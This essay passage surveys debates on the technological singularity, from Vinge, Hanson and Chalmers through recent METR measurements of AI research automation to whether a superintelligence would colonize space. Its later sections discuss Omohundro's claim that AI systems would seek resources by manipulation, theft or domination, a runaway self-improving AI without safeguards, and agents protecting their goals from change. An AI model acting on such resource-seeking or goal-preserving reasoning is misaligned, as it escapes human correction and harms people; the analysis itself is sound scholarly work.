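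Another contributor, Alexander Chislenko, preferred the name "Concept Horizon" because it implies an observer, many possible points of entry and a position that keeps moving. He added that the singularity had already arrived for most people, because nobody had an adequate model of how modern civilization develops.

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) continued the argument on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. Vinge joined in and reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if technical progress continues for another few years, and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He wrote that speculating about the results was fine, and he ranked several scenarios by likelihood. Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge meant little more than that big changes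 will come with superhuman minds.

Vinge's two points are much easier to defend than the claim that nothing past the singularity can be predicted, and they fit the milder wording of his 2005 talk. But only that stronger claim would justify a comparison with the interior of a black hole, since "less understandable" implies only that prediction becomes harder.

### Goldfish, dogs and butterflies

The best argument that people can't predict what lies beyond the singularity is an analogy. Vinge suggested that people would be as permanently unable to understand posthumans, the beings that would succeed them, as goldfish are to understand people.

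Hanson disputed the analogy's assumption that minds can be ranked on a single scale, with each baffled by anything far enough above it. Goldfish fail to understand people, he argued, because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, not because the gap is so wide. Human beings have general language and sciences of mind that can describe minds unlike their own. They learned a good deal about quantum computers within a few years of taking them seriously. Groups also understand things that no single member does, so humanity's understanding need not be limited to what one person can grasp.

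Damien Sullivan, a contributor to both discussions, compared people and superior minds to computers with different amounts of memory. The computer with more memory works faster, but both can run the same kinds of programs. He suspected that a patient person could eventually follow anything a superior mind explained.

Vinge's 1993 essay contains a reply to this. He distinguished weak superhumanity (a human-like mind running very fast) from strong superhumanity (a better kind of mind). He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of its own time, would ever reach a human insight. There may be another threshold above people, as language is a threshold above dogs. Hanson cannot rule this out, because a creature below such a threshold might have no idea that it was missing anything, but the dog example does not show that the threshold exists. Hanson's point defeats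 the claim that people would *certainly* be like goldfish, though they still might be.

Understanding a mind is also different from predicting its behaviour. According to LessWrong Wiki, Vinge reasoned that predicting an agent requires being at least as smart as the agent. This is plausible for the details of a plan but often false for the outcome. A passenger in a strange city cannot predict the turns a good taxi driver will make, but can predict that the taxi will arrive at the airport, because the passenger knows the destination and the driver's skill makes the prediction more reliable.

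Hal Finney, a programmer, argued on the email list that some prediction is possible without any understanding. Insects have built-in models of the world that work tolerably well on people. A butterfly avoids large animals, which helps it escape humans with nets. Lice and cockroaches live off people without knowing anything about them. Finney concluded that people might likewise predict the aspects of posthuman behaviour that fall within human concepts and miss the rest.

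Finney's examples somewhat favor his argument, because they come from species that have survived. Natural selection also had a long time to adapt lice to human bodies, while people would have no such history with the first superintelligence. A cockroach's instincts did not prepare it for insecticide. His argument does establish that ignorance of a mind can be partial, but what people fail to predict could be what matters most to them.

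Bostrom thought that the most useful thing to know about a superintelligence would be its goals. Under what he called the track hypothesis, each plausible set of values has a state of the world that satisfies it best, and a superintelligence with those values would steer toward that state. Forecasters could then consider a fairly short list of end states without knowing how the superintelligence would reach any of them. He acknowledged that it might be hard to calculate what a given end state would look like, and that people might never grasp what living in it would feel like. The hypothesis also depends on the machine having values that someone could identify beforehand. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that a superintelligence would have unintended values only if its builders made a serious mistake. If they did, the list might not include the actual outcome.

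### What science fiction shows

Vinge's original evidence for the wall came from writing science fiction. In the *Omni* article he wrote that a story set more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between, to slow progress enough to keep the world intelligible. Later novels, including his own, found other solutions. In Vinge's *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), as SF Encyclopedia describes it, the characters spend the crucial period in suspended time and come back to find humanity gone. In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), people who remain recognizably human watch from outside as machines remake the solar system. Broderick (2012) observes that the problem rarely stops science-fiction writers, who can at least describe the accelerating change that leads up to the singularity.

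These novels are weak evidence about whether forecasting is possible. A story has to be intelligible but does not have to be correct, so Stross could write one even if nobody can forecast. For the same reason, the discomfort of novelists in the 1980s was never good evidence that forecasting would become impossible.

### What can still be said about space

If nothing beyond Vinge's wall could be predicted, nobody would have grounds for saying whether machines would fill the galaxy or stay at home. Yet Vinge himself made a claim about what lies beyond it when he suggested that the sky looks empty because civilizations past their own singularities are too weird for us to interact with. Bostrom did so too, and deliberately, when he forecast that a superintelligence would start a wave of colonization.

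In the fog, some claims remain visible for much longer than others, and those that rest on physics should last longest. Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, proposed in the symposium that people begin by working out what even a dominant artificial intelligence could *not* do. He gave several examples:

- If signals could travel faster than light, then by special relativity they could also travel into the past, which is a strong reason to think that they can't.
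- In 1982 two groups of researchers proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only mathematics that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits without new physics.
- Computer scientists have proved that some problems have no efficient solution, even on a quantum computer.

Sandberg's survey gives another physical limit. A one-kilogram system with a radius of one metre can apparently hold no more than about 10^43 bits of information, which is finite but far more than any existing memory holds.

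A superintelligence could discover better physics, since general relativity fails at gravitational singularities and must be incomplete. But any replacement has to agree with relativity wherever experiments have confirmed it, as relativity agrees with Newton's laws at low speeds, and physicists have tested the light-speed limit very thoroughly. A way around the limit is possible, but only if the laws of physics allow one. Intelligence alone could not create it, just as no amount of intelligence would let someone find a largest prime number.

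Physical limits rule out some outcomes but don't determine which of the others will happen. If a machine civilization begins sending out craft, then a hundred years later it will not have reached any star more than 100 light-years away, however strange its thinking. Whether it will have settled a star 50 light-years away depends on its engineering and on what it wants. Bostrom's colonization wave relies on forecasts about both the speed of light and the civilization's wants, and the forecasts about wants are less secure.

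This uncertainty is no reason to give up forecasting. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom concedes that predictions about technology and society are notoriously unreliable, but he calls it misguided to do without them altogether. Brand wrote that when people treat the next few decades as unknowable, they start to see haste as a virtue and once-reckless behaviour as decisive.

### "Past the event horizon"

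In June 2025 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, brought the comparison back into the news when he began *The Gentle Singularity* with the words "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started" (Altman, 2025).

Altman seems to have used the event horizon to mean a point of no return. He can't have meant that the future had become unpredictable, because he went on to predict it. He wrote that humanity was close to building digital superintelligence, that the least likely part of the work was done, and that the insights behind current systems would take people very far. An event horizon really is a point of no return, though Vinge's comparison made little use of that property. Altman also remarked that things were so far much less weird than it seemed they should be. This matches the physics, perhaps by accident, since someone who crosses the horizon of a large black hole notices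 nothing.

Altman's statement is hard to test because, if passing the point of no return feels like nothing, ordinary life in 2025 was evidence neither for nor against it. Nothing can escape a black hole because nothing travels faster than light. Altman gives no comparable reason in his opening why people could not slow or stop the development of AI, and a company's intention to continue does not make stopping impossible.

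Fortune (2025) took the phrase to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself, and reported that new research suggested he might be right. This reading equates Altman's event horizon with Good's intelligence explosion, merging two of Yudkowsky's schools. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi) objected instead to the word "gentle". In *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, he accused Altman of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when by default it would not be. Altman and Mowshowitz disagreed about whether what lies beyond the supposed horizon would be good, but both made forecasts about it rather than treating it as unknowable.

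Fortune's reading of the phrase is at least testable, because researchers can measure how much AI systems contribute to building better ones and whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder.

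## Whether intelligence would jump

People who use "singularity" as a metaphor usually mean that machine intelligence jumps from roughly human to far beyond human so quickly that history seems to divide into a before and an after. The jump could be in level, rate or kind, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

In a jump in level, a quantity rises suddenly and then goes on much as before. The power of explosives jumped this way in 1945. The Hiroshima bomb weighed about 4.4 tonnes and released as much energy as about 15,000 tonnes of TNT, some 3,400 times as much as its own weight in TNT would release. The best chemical explosives release less than twice as much energy as the same weight of TNT.

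When the rate of growth jumps, output grows faster from then on but doesn't suddenly increase at that moment. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, quotes Hanson's estimates that the human economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it, and every 15 years in the industrial era. The first farmers may have produced hardly more than their neighbours, but their descendants' economy grew almost 300 times faster than the economy before farming.

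A change in kind brings abilities that did not exist before. In his 2005 talk, Vinge listed fire, agriculture, the printing press and the beginning of life as possible comparisons for the singularity, and thought the rise of humankind within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest. No other animal had writing or law, so humans did not gain them by doubling an ability apes already had. But a change in kind need not be sudden, since this one took hundreds of thousands of years.

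A hard takeoff, lasting perhaps 100 hours, would be a jump in level. A soft takeoff, lasting years, could involve a jump in rate, a change in kind, both or neither. Vinge thought people might disagree about when a soft takeoff began and ended. He compared the onset of a hard takeoff to an avalanche, and imagined it starting as a side effect of an innocent experiment, as a marketing coup or at the climax of an arms race. He found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard takeoff. He hoped that using computers to enhance human intelligence would at least let researchers keep up with events.

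### Good's argument and Chalmers's premises

By Good's definition, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He wrote that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, but this does not follow, because the better machine might be only slightly better, take fifty years to design, or be the last improvement anyone finds.

The philosopher David Chalmers filled in the missing steps in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010). He writes "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for superintelligence, which he puts at least as far above the best human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises:

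- *Equivalence.* There will be AI before long, by which he means within centuries. The brain is a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without any foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do it faster.
- *Extension.* If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, because people will probably build AI by a method they can go on improving, such as machine learning. Not every method qualifies. Chalmers points out that better sex does not produce cleverer babies, and past a certain point a more accurate emulation of a brain is not a more intelligent one.
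- *Amplification.* If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades, because each machine can design a better one.

All three hold only in the absence of what Chalmers calls defeaters: disasters, a lack of desire to continue, or deliberate prevention.

Amplification is the hardest premise to defend. It rests on a "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the 49th successor is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first machine. But Chalmers also considers diminishing returns, where a gain of 10% leads to a gain of 5%, then 2.5%, and so on. Each machine is then still more intelligent than the last, but none is more than about 21% more intelligent than the first.

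Chalmers finds the thesis plausible because small differences in ability can produce large differences in results. For example, Alan Turing designed a computer, whereas an average person designs nothing of importance. But this is a single striking case, and Turing built on other mathematicians' work. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind the hypothesis are scientifically implausible and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has overcome the reasons for doubting them.

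The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. Chalmers concedes that if it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. Hutter shows that a change of scale can also turn steady progress into a jump. If a chess program's strength rises steadily from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect play, then its intelligence measured as 1/(1 − strength) becomes infinite when it reaches 1. A claim that intelligence will jump therefore means little unless the scale tracks something people care about, such as how many diseases the machine can cure.

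Even if all three premises are true, intelligence need not jump. A hundredfold rise over 30 years is growth of 17% a year, which is fast but smooth.

### Whether each gain makes the next one easier

Hanson criticized the idea behind the proportionality thesis in his 1998 comment on Vinge. He described an engineer whose task is to make itself 1% smarter. If the task stays equally hard as the engineer gets smarter, each round takes less time than the one before, and its intelligence becomes infinite within a finite time. But people tend to make the easiest improvements first, so the task gets harder.

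He gave several examples. Students learn how to learn, yet the value of more schooling eventually falls. Factory workers improve more and more slowly. Average IQ scores rose greatly over the twentieth century, but at a steady pace. Computers made engineers much more capable for decades without speeding up Moore's law, the regular doubling of components on a chip, because chips became harder to design.

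So self-improvement accelerates only if each gain in ability speeds up research by more than the growing difficulty of the remaining problems slows it down. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a condition that researchers can try to measure. It uses A for the efficiency of AI algorithms, so when A doubles, developers need half as much computing to train a model of a given ability. With the number of researchers and computers fixed, A grows exponentially if a 1% rise in A raises the pace of discovery by exactly 1%. If the pace rises by less than 1%, A's growth rate falls toward zero. If it rises by more than 1%, the growth rate keeps increasing, and if that percentage stays constant, A follows the blow-up equation.

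In older industries, from farming to semiconductors, the figure is well below 1, which supports Hanson. AI adds a second effect, because better algorithms produce more capable models, and these can help find better algorithms. The condition becomes

s + p·q > 1

Here s is the direct effect of A on the pace of discovery, p is the percentage by which capabilities rise when A rises by 1%, and q is the percentage by which the pace of discovery rises when capabilities rise by 1%. If s and p·q are both 0.4, then s + p·q is 0.8 and growth slows. If models become more useful to researchers and p·q rises to 0.7, the sum is 1.1 and growth accelerates without any new people or computers.

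This partly answers Hanson. Most of his examples lack this kind of feedback, since a student who learns faster does not build a faster student. Chip engineers did use the chips they designed, but people still did most of the thinking. His examples show that s is small, but not how large p·q could become once machines do the research.

An observed speed-up does not prove that the condition holds, either. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out that progress can accelerate in calendar time even while each further improvement takes more work, because more contributors can work in parallel and share their results. Cunningham and colleagues assume, from several estimates, that AI companies' research staff and computing have each roughly tripled every year.

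Even feedback that is strong at first can weaken. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps that cost $50 million each, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that step 100 times cheaper reduces the total from $100 million to $50.5 million, and any further improvement to it saves almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a "growth spurt" and think it likely. Over a long enough period, a growth spurt amounts to a jump in level that leaves the long-run growth rate unchanged.

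In 2005, Vinge described a worse possibility, in which software's effectiveness rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's effectiveness. Each doubling of the hardware's effectiveness would then add the same amount to the software's. Large software projects would fail, demand for better hardware would disappear, and people would be left with software thousands of years old.

The philosopher Max More, who also contributed to the 1998 symposium, doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow human-level AI. He noted that cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence and have not yet used it to reach a higher level. A machine that thought faster would still have to run experiments and wait for results. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". Even if superintelligence arrived suddenly, he thought its effects would be gradual, because it would need money and the cooperation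 of slower people and companies.

Chalmers's extension premise offers a reply to the point about cognitive scientists. They cannot rewrite their own brains, but programmers can rewrite a program, copy it and test the changes. The point about waiting is harder to answer, because AI research itself depends on experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs took 10% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and experiments took the rest.

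More money would pay for more experiments. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in each sector helps research in the others, and higher output pays for further research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors produced a singularity within six years. The simulation assumes full automation of software research, so it is not evidence that such automation is close. Local opposition can interrupt investment in computing. It led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures in Cunningham and colleagues.

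### Faster minds and better minds

Some arguments for a jump are really about speed. Ray Solomonoff, an early researcher in artificial intelligence, made one in 1985, and Yudkowsky later gave a short version. Suppose computer designers double the speed of computers with every two years of work. Once the designers are computers, each doubling halves the time needed for the next. The first takes two years, the second one year and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. Chalmers accepts that the laws of physics rule out infinitely many doublings, but thinks the process might still push speed a long way towards the physical limits.

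Hutter distinguishes this speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. If someone runs a simulated world and its inhabitants twice as fast, the inhabitants think the same thoughts as before and notice only that the outside world seems to slow down. People outside see activity too fast to follow. They could record it and replay it in slow motion for a while, but eventually it might look like noise, because perfectly compressed information is indistinguishable from randomness. An intelligence explosion might therefore happen without anyone inside or outside being able to observe it.

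The result changes if the thinker speeds up but its surroundings do not. It then has more time to consider each observation, so its decisions should improve, though perhaps only up to a point, since it has no more information than before. If the extra computing power is used to run more thinkers instead, no individual thinker becomes more intelligent. A larger society may invent more per year, but Hutter sees no clear link between how many people are involved in a decision and how intelligent it is.

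Hutter also asks whether intelligence has a maximum. In tic-tac-toe, thinking faster cannot improve on a perfect strategy. Hutter and a colleague define intelligence in general as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Their definition gives every agent a score between 0 and 1, with a theoretical agent called AIXI at the top. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real machines could only approach the maximum. A maximum would rule out infinite intelligence but still allow a large jump if humans are far below it. Hutter thinks they are, though he cannot exclude the possibility that they are already near the top.

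The distinction between speed and intelligence might matter less to people living alongside such machines. Chalmers argues that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would have at least some of the effects of an intelligence explosion. If simulated engineers of ordinary talent did a century of work in a year, everyone else would see a jump in technology. More's objection still applies to any work that requires waiting for experiments.

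### What researchers have measured

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) reports that task length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024 and 6 hours in 2025, and had reached about 12 hours early in 2026. Between 2022 and 2025 it grew by a factor of eight to ten each year, which is extremely fast but steady exponential growth, without a jump in level or rate.

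Over a longer period, the rate does seem to have jumped. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR put the doubling time for task length at 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole series since 2019. Task length would grow about 17-fold in a year at the faster rate and less than fourfold at the slower one. The 89-day figure may be too short. In March, METR lowered its values for recent models by up to 20% to correct them, and later estimates from the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic are closer to four months.

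METR also warned in May that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Its result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was "at least 16 hours", so this series could not show the size of any jump since then.

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. These figures are based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The rise is close to a jump in the level of automation, but progress need not have sped up nearly as much. If that 26% of the work took no time and the rest took as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 35% faster.

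Cunningham and colleagues come closest to testing the returns condition. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. By their estimate, progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the index made AI research at least 15% more productive. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the 15% threshold, so the condition does not seem to hold yet.

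The calculation is very rough, as its authors acknowledge. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a twofold gain would be only about 4% a point. But the 15% threshold is uncertain too. It assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the same paper also lists an estimate of ten times. With that estimate and everything else unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7%, so a gain of 9% a point would be enough. The authors also believe the gain per point has been increasing. Two of them wrote in a research note for METR (2026) that the evidence for any particular bottleneck is not overwhelming, and that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

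Surveys show similar uncertainty about whether progress would suddenly speed up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers about the argument that, once AI does nearly all research and development, feedback could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. The typical answer gave the argument a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct, about the same as in 2016. In a METR study from August 2025, experts and forecasters with strong track records estimated the chance that effective computing for AI would be growing three times as fast by 2029. The median estimate was 20% among the experts and 8% among the forecasters.

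A paper by more than 20 researchers, which the magazine Exame reported on in September 2026, mentions tentative extrapolations in which AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. This would not require a jump in intelligence. If the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months from 12 hours in early 2026, it reaches about 1,500 hours by mid-2028, or roughly nine months of full-time work.

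None of these measurements would clearly reveal a change in kind. METR defines the length of a task by how long a person takes to do it, so a task that no person could do has no length. Cunningham and colleagues think AI is more likely to accelerate first at work whose results it can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. It might solve famous mathematical problems while improving slowly at messier work, including judging which research ideas are worth pursuing. If AI research needs that judgement to keep advancing, the acceleration could stall while scores in mathematics and programming keep rising.

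## Whether an intelligence explosion would lead to expansion into space

Suppose that AI research does accelerate itself until machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence. Bostrom forecast in 1998 that a superintelligence would then start a "spherical colonization wave" that would travel into space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. The wave would be spherical because craft would leave in all directions at about the same speed. Inside it, the superintelligence would rearrange matter into whatever structures best served its values.

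Bostrom stated this forecast without much argument. It needs four premises:

1. An intelligence explosion brings technology close to the limits that physics sets.
2. With such technology, expansion is cheap.
3. Some agent that has the technology wants more matter and energy than its home supplies.
4. Nothing stops that agent.

A person can find every premise likely and still doubt the conclusion. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true, given that the earlier ones were true, the chance that all four were true would be about 41%.

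### Advanced technology and the cost of one probe

An intelligence explosion would bring a civilization to the limits of technology quickly, but slower progress would serve just as well for expansion into space. In *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, the physicist Olson (2015) models how life might spread over billions of years. He assumes that each expanding civilization masters technology in a short time relative to that timescale. He cites an intelligence explosion in support of this assumption, but adds that technological growth along an S-shaped curve should give the same result.

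Expansion into space would require industry as well as intelligence. In the preprint *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, independent researcher Ivliev (2026) lists what a civilization needs before its machines can spread without help from home. It needs AI that can plan over long periods, robots that build and repair, ways to turn ice, metal and rock into supplies, and factories in space for at least some critical components. It also needs computers that run for centuries and craft with a reasonable chance of reaching another star. Ivliev guesses that humanity is 50 to 200 years from this point. A superintelligence might get there much sooner, but it would still have to build the machines and wait for test results.

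A superintelligence might also decide not to expand into space. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) considers a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals or opposition, which can therefore set policy for the whole world. A singleton might decide against developing a technology because it has no use for the technology, because development would take too many resources, because its values forbid it, because it has promised not to, or because it fears the technology would threaten its own stability. The last reason applies quite well to starships, since distant colonies could become rivals. Bostrom nevertheless expects a singleton to develop self-replicating probes, because better technology would help with many different goals.

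The claim that expansion would take few of a civilization's resources depends on these self-replicating probes. The civilization only has to build and launch one that works, because probes build the rest from material at their destinations. If each probe builds two successors, the newest generation outnumbers the roughly 20 billion galaxies within reach after 35 generations. Reaching a billion times as many galaxies would take only 30 more generations and no extra resources from home. This assumes that the civilization has enough resources for the first launch and that the copying keeps working.

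### Why more resources would serve most goals

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have "drives", tendencies that appear unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One of these is a drive to acquire resources. In one of his examples, a robot built to play chess has no interest in wealth or power, but it would play better with more computing power, so it has a reason to get more. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a page on Omohundro's website, warns that if others hold the resources, such systems will have a motive to get them by trade, manipulation, theft, domination or murder.

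Bostrom thinks the word "drive" is misleading because it suggests an inner urge. People with very different goals fill in their tax returns, usually without feeling a drive to, because not doing it would get in the way of those goals. He calls the general pattern instrumental convergence, meaning that agents with different goals are likely to pursue the same means when those means are useful for a wide range of goals. Matter and energy are among the most widely useful means. With mature technology, an agent could use them to think faster or for longer, create new minds, store backups or build defences. Bostrom points out that these projects could easily use up more than one planet.

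Whether most goals would lead a superintelligent agent to seek resources depends on how one counts goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examines this thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose basic desires are unknown. This is a fair way to test a claim about all possible minds, but people will know something about the goals of the machines they build, because design and training influence those goals. Real systems could therefore have a stronger or weaker tendency to seek resources than Sia.

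A single agent that wants more resources would be enough for colonization if nothing stopped it, even if most goals didn't lead to expansion. Olson suggests two ways this could happen. A civilization that has perfected its technology can increase its abilities further only by using more matter, perhaps to build a brain a billion light-years across. Or someone might switch on a self-improving AI with a crude goal such as "maximize performance" and no adequate safeguards, and it would have no reason to stop at the edge of its home world or galaxy.

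People might also supply the motive for expanding into space. In 2025 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, spoke of people travelling to the stars and colonizing the galaxy with the help of AI. In March 2026, as Ivliev reports, SpaceX, Tesla and xAI announced a factory meant to produce enough AI chips each year to draw a terawatt of power, with about 80% of them going into orbit. SpaceX's first satellite design carries computers that draw about 120 kilowatts, so the plan would require nearly 7 million such satellites a year. In the long run, the companies also envision making solar panels on the Moon and launching AI satellites into deep space. These statements express hope or commercial ambition, and are not evidence that anyone can do these things or that a superintelligence would want to.

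### Goals that can be satisfied

The claim that resources are useful for most goals is easiest to accept for goals with no upper limit, such as creating as many happy minds as possible. Bostrom also tests it on a goal that looks very limited, making 32 paperclips. An agent with this goal can never be completely certain that it has succeeded. It could keep using more resources to recheck the paperclips, and if it loses nothing by checking, it has no reason to stop.

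Suppose that after the agent finishes, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that something is wrong, and that each round of checks and repairs removes nine-tenths of the remaining risk. The first round raises the chance of success by 0.0009, the next by 0.00009, and so on. The gains never reach zero, but all the rounds together cannot add more than 0.001. If the agent counted each round as a loss of even a millionth of the value of success, it would stop after three.

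So Bostrom's conclusion depends on the checks having almost no downside. Sending out probes to support them would be risky, since a faulty probe might return and threaten the paperclips. The designers could also tell the agent that 99.9% certainty is enough. An agent with a limited goal might still expand, but only if the details of its goal favour expansion and the drawbacks are small enough.

Bostrom's other case is an agent that cares only about what happens on its home planet. It could still use resources from elsewhere to work out better ways of running the planet and to defend it. Defence is the more convincing motive, at least if the agent thinks others might come. If it has good evidence that nobody else is within reach, its own probes may be the most likely source of future enemies.

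Some goals have no limit, but expansion does less to advance them as distances grow. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, point out that the expansion of the universe will eventually cut off communication between distant parts of a civilization. Further expansion would still be worthwhile for a civilization that values the happiness of individual minds, but one that values knowledge shared by all its members would gain much less from spreading beyond a single supercluster, a large group of galaxy clusters.

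Impatience is another obstacle. Suppose an agent values anything 1% less for each year that it has to wait. Bostrom argues that expansion won't stop being worthwhile for such an agent after some future date, because discounting shrinks the cost of a later probe along with its benefit. But the benefit arrives later than the cost, by the length of the trip. A ten-year trip to a neighbouring star reduces the value of the benefit by about 10%, while a trip to the Andromeda galaxy, which takes about five million years at half the speed of light, reduces it to practically nothing. The agent might therefore settle the Milky Way star by star but never leave it.

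Sandberg and colleagues doubt that advanced civilizations would be so impatient. People discount the future partly because they might not live to see it, but a mature civilization would face fewer dangers. It could also switch off its minds while it waited, so that any wait would feel like an instant. And if impatient civilizations never begin the longest projects, any civilization found carrying one out will be patient.

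### When a few expanders are enough

Olson accepts that most advanced civilizations might stay at home, but argues that the ones that expand "will end up controlling essentially all of the resources of the universe". Ivliev argues similarly against explanations in which every civilization declines to expand, because a single old civilization could seed a large region within millions of years.

If N civilizations decide independently, and each has a probability p of expanding, the chance that at least one does so is

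1 − (1 − p)^N

If each civilization independently has a 1% chance of expanding into space, the chance that at least one does is 1% for one civilization, 63% for a hundred and more than 99.99% for a thousand. With enough civilizations, some expansion is likely even if almost all of them prefer to stay at home.

The formula assumes the civilizations decide independently. If all thousand discover the same good reason to stay home, they are in effect making one decision, and the chance that any of them expands is far lower than 99.99%. But the reason would have to persuade all of them, including any that are confused or badly designed.

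The argument also applies to rivals on Earth. If ten companies or governments can each launch a probe, the tenth can still do so when the other nine refuse, and some may launch early because they expect others to. The argument is much weaker if a singleton decides for everyone, because a 1% chance of expansion then stays at 1%. Bostrom thinks the first superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, which is more likely if it gets far ahead quickly. A hard takeoff would make advanced technology arrive sooner, but it could also remove the competition that makes expansion nearly certain.

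A singleton that decides against expansion can reverse that decision later, but a wave of replicating probes may be impossible to recall. If the singleton had a 0.1% chance per century of changing its mind, there would be a 63% chance of a launch within 100,000 years, and a delay of that length would shrink the reachable universe by only about 0.002%. So a singleton would have to be extremely stable never to expand. It might be, since Bostrom argues that agents have a strong reason to protect their final goals from change. A future version with other goals would not pursue the present ones.

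The selection argument also supports a stronger conclusion about the universe as a whole than about Earth. If one civilization in a thousand expands, it may end up with nearly everything, but the chance that Earth's superintelligence will expand is still 1 in 1,000. Olson's model requires expanders to be rare, because astronomers see no sign of them.

### Replicators as a danger

In 1983 Carl Sagan and William Newman objected to the idea that advanced civilizations would send self-replicating probes through the galaxy. According to Ivliev, they warned that such civilizations might avoid making replicators because unrestrained ones could become a dangerous infection.

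Olson replies that this objection applies only to badly designed probes, which copy themselves forever and use up what their makers wanted, or which mutate until they do. He argues that a civilization could write better instructions, and he sees no fundamental barrier to protecting them from mutation. The 35 generations of doubling described above would produce about 69 billion probes. If one set of instructions in a million went wrong in copying, about 69,000 of those probes would be faulty. If each probe instead carried three sets and followed the instructions that matched in at least two, it would be faulty only if two sets failed. That would happen in about three probes in a trillion, so the expected number of faulty probes would fall to 0.2. This works only if the errors are independent, and a mistake in the original design would be in all three sets in every probe.

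Ivliev proposes controlled replication, in which each probe makes only two or three successors and the civilization at home can shut any of them down. The number of probes would still grow exponentially unless they also counted generations and stopped after a set number. An order to shut down would take 10,000 years to reach a probe 10,000 light-years away, so the limits would have to be built into the probes from the start.

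Sagan and Newman's worry could easily lead a cautious singleton to stay at home, or to use craft that can't copy themselves and build each one itself. It is less likely to restrain every civilization if there are many, and the runaway AI in Olson's example would not share it.

### Turning inward

In 2012 the futurist John Smart proposed the transcension hypothesis, in which advanced civilizations turn inward, toward ever denser and more efficient computing, instead of spreading out. The title of his paper claims that they "invariably leave our universe". The preference for small computers has a sound physical basis. Light takes about three nanoseconds to cross a metre but years to travel between neighbouring stars, so a mind spread over many stars could hardly function as a single mind.

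Turning inward requires fewer outside resources than any other alternative to a colonization wave, because a civilization could do it using only the material around its own star. If every civilization turned inward, or if a singleton did so on Earth, there would be no wave.

Olson doesn't dispute that many civilizations may do this. His model requires only that some don't, so for him everything depends on the word "invariably". Ivliev argues that even a civilization that turns inward should send out backups, because anything in one place can be destroyed in one disaster. His condition is

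p·V > c

where p is the chance per billion years of a disaster that destroys a civilization without backups, V is the value it places on survival, and c is the cost of the backups. If p is 1% and c is a billionth of everything the civilization has, then V needs to be worth only a ten-millionth of everything it has.

Ivliev concludes that only a civilization that faces no risk, or cares nothing for its long-term survival, could reasonably refuse. This conclusion is too strong because the condition leaves out any danger from the backups themselves. If a distant backup had a 1% chance of growing into a hostile rival that destroyed its makers, that risk would cancel the whole benefit in this example. A civilization might then do better to keep its backups in its own solar system, where it could watch them, although a single exploding star could destroy them all.

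### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg and colleagues suggest that advanced civilizations might be asleep. They call this aestivation, the word for sleeping through a season that is too warm. Their argument starts with Landauer's principle, which says that erasing one bit of information at temperature T requires at least the energy

E = kT·ln 2

where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. A computer can avoid most erasing if it works reversibly, keeping enough information to retrace its steps. But it still makes occasional errors, and it has to erase information to correct them.

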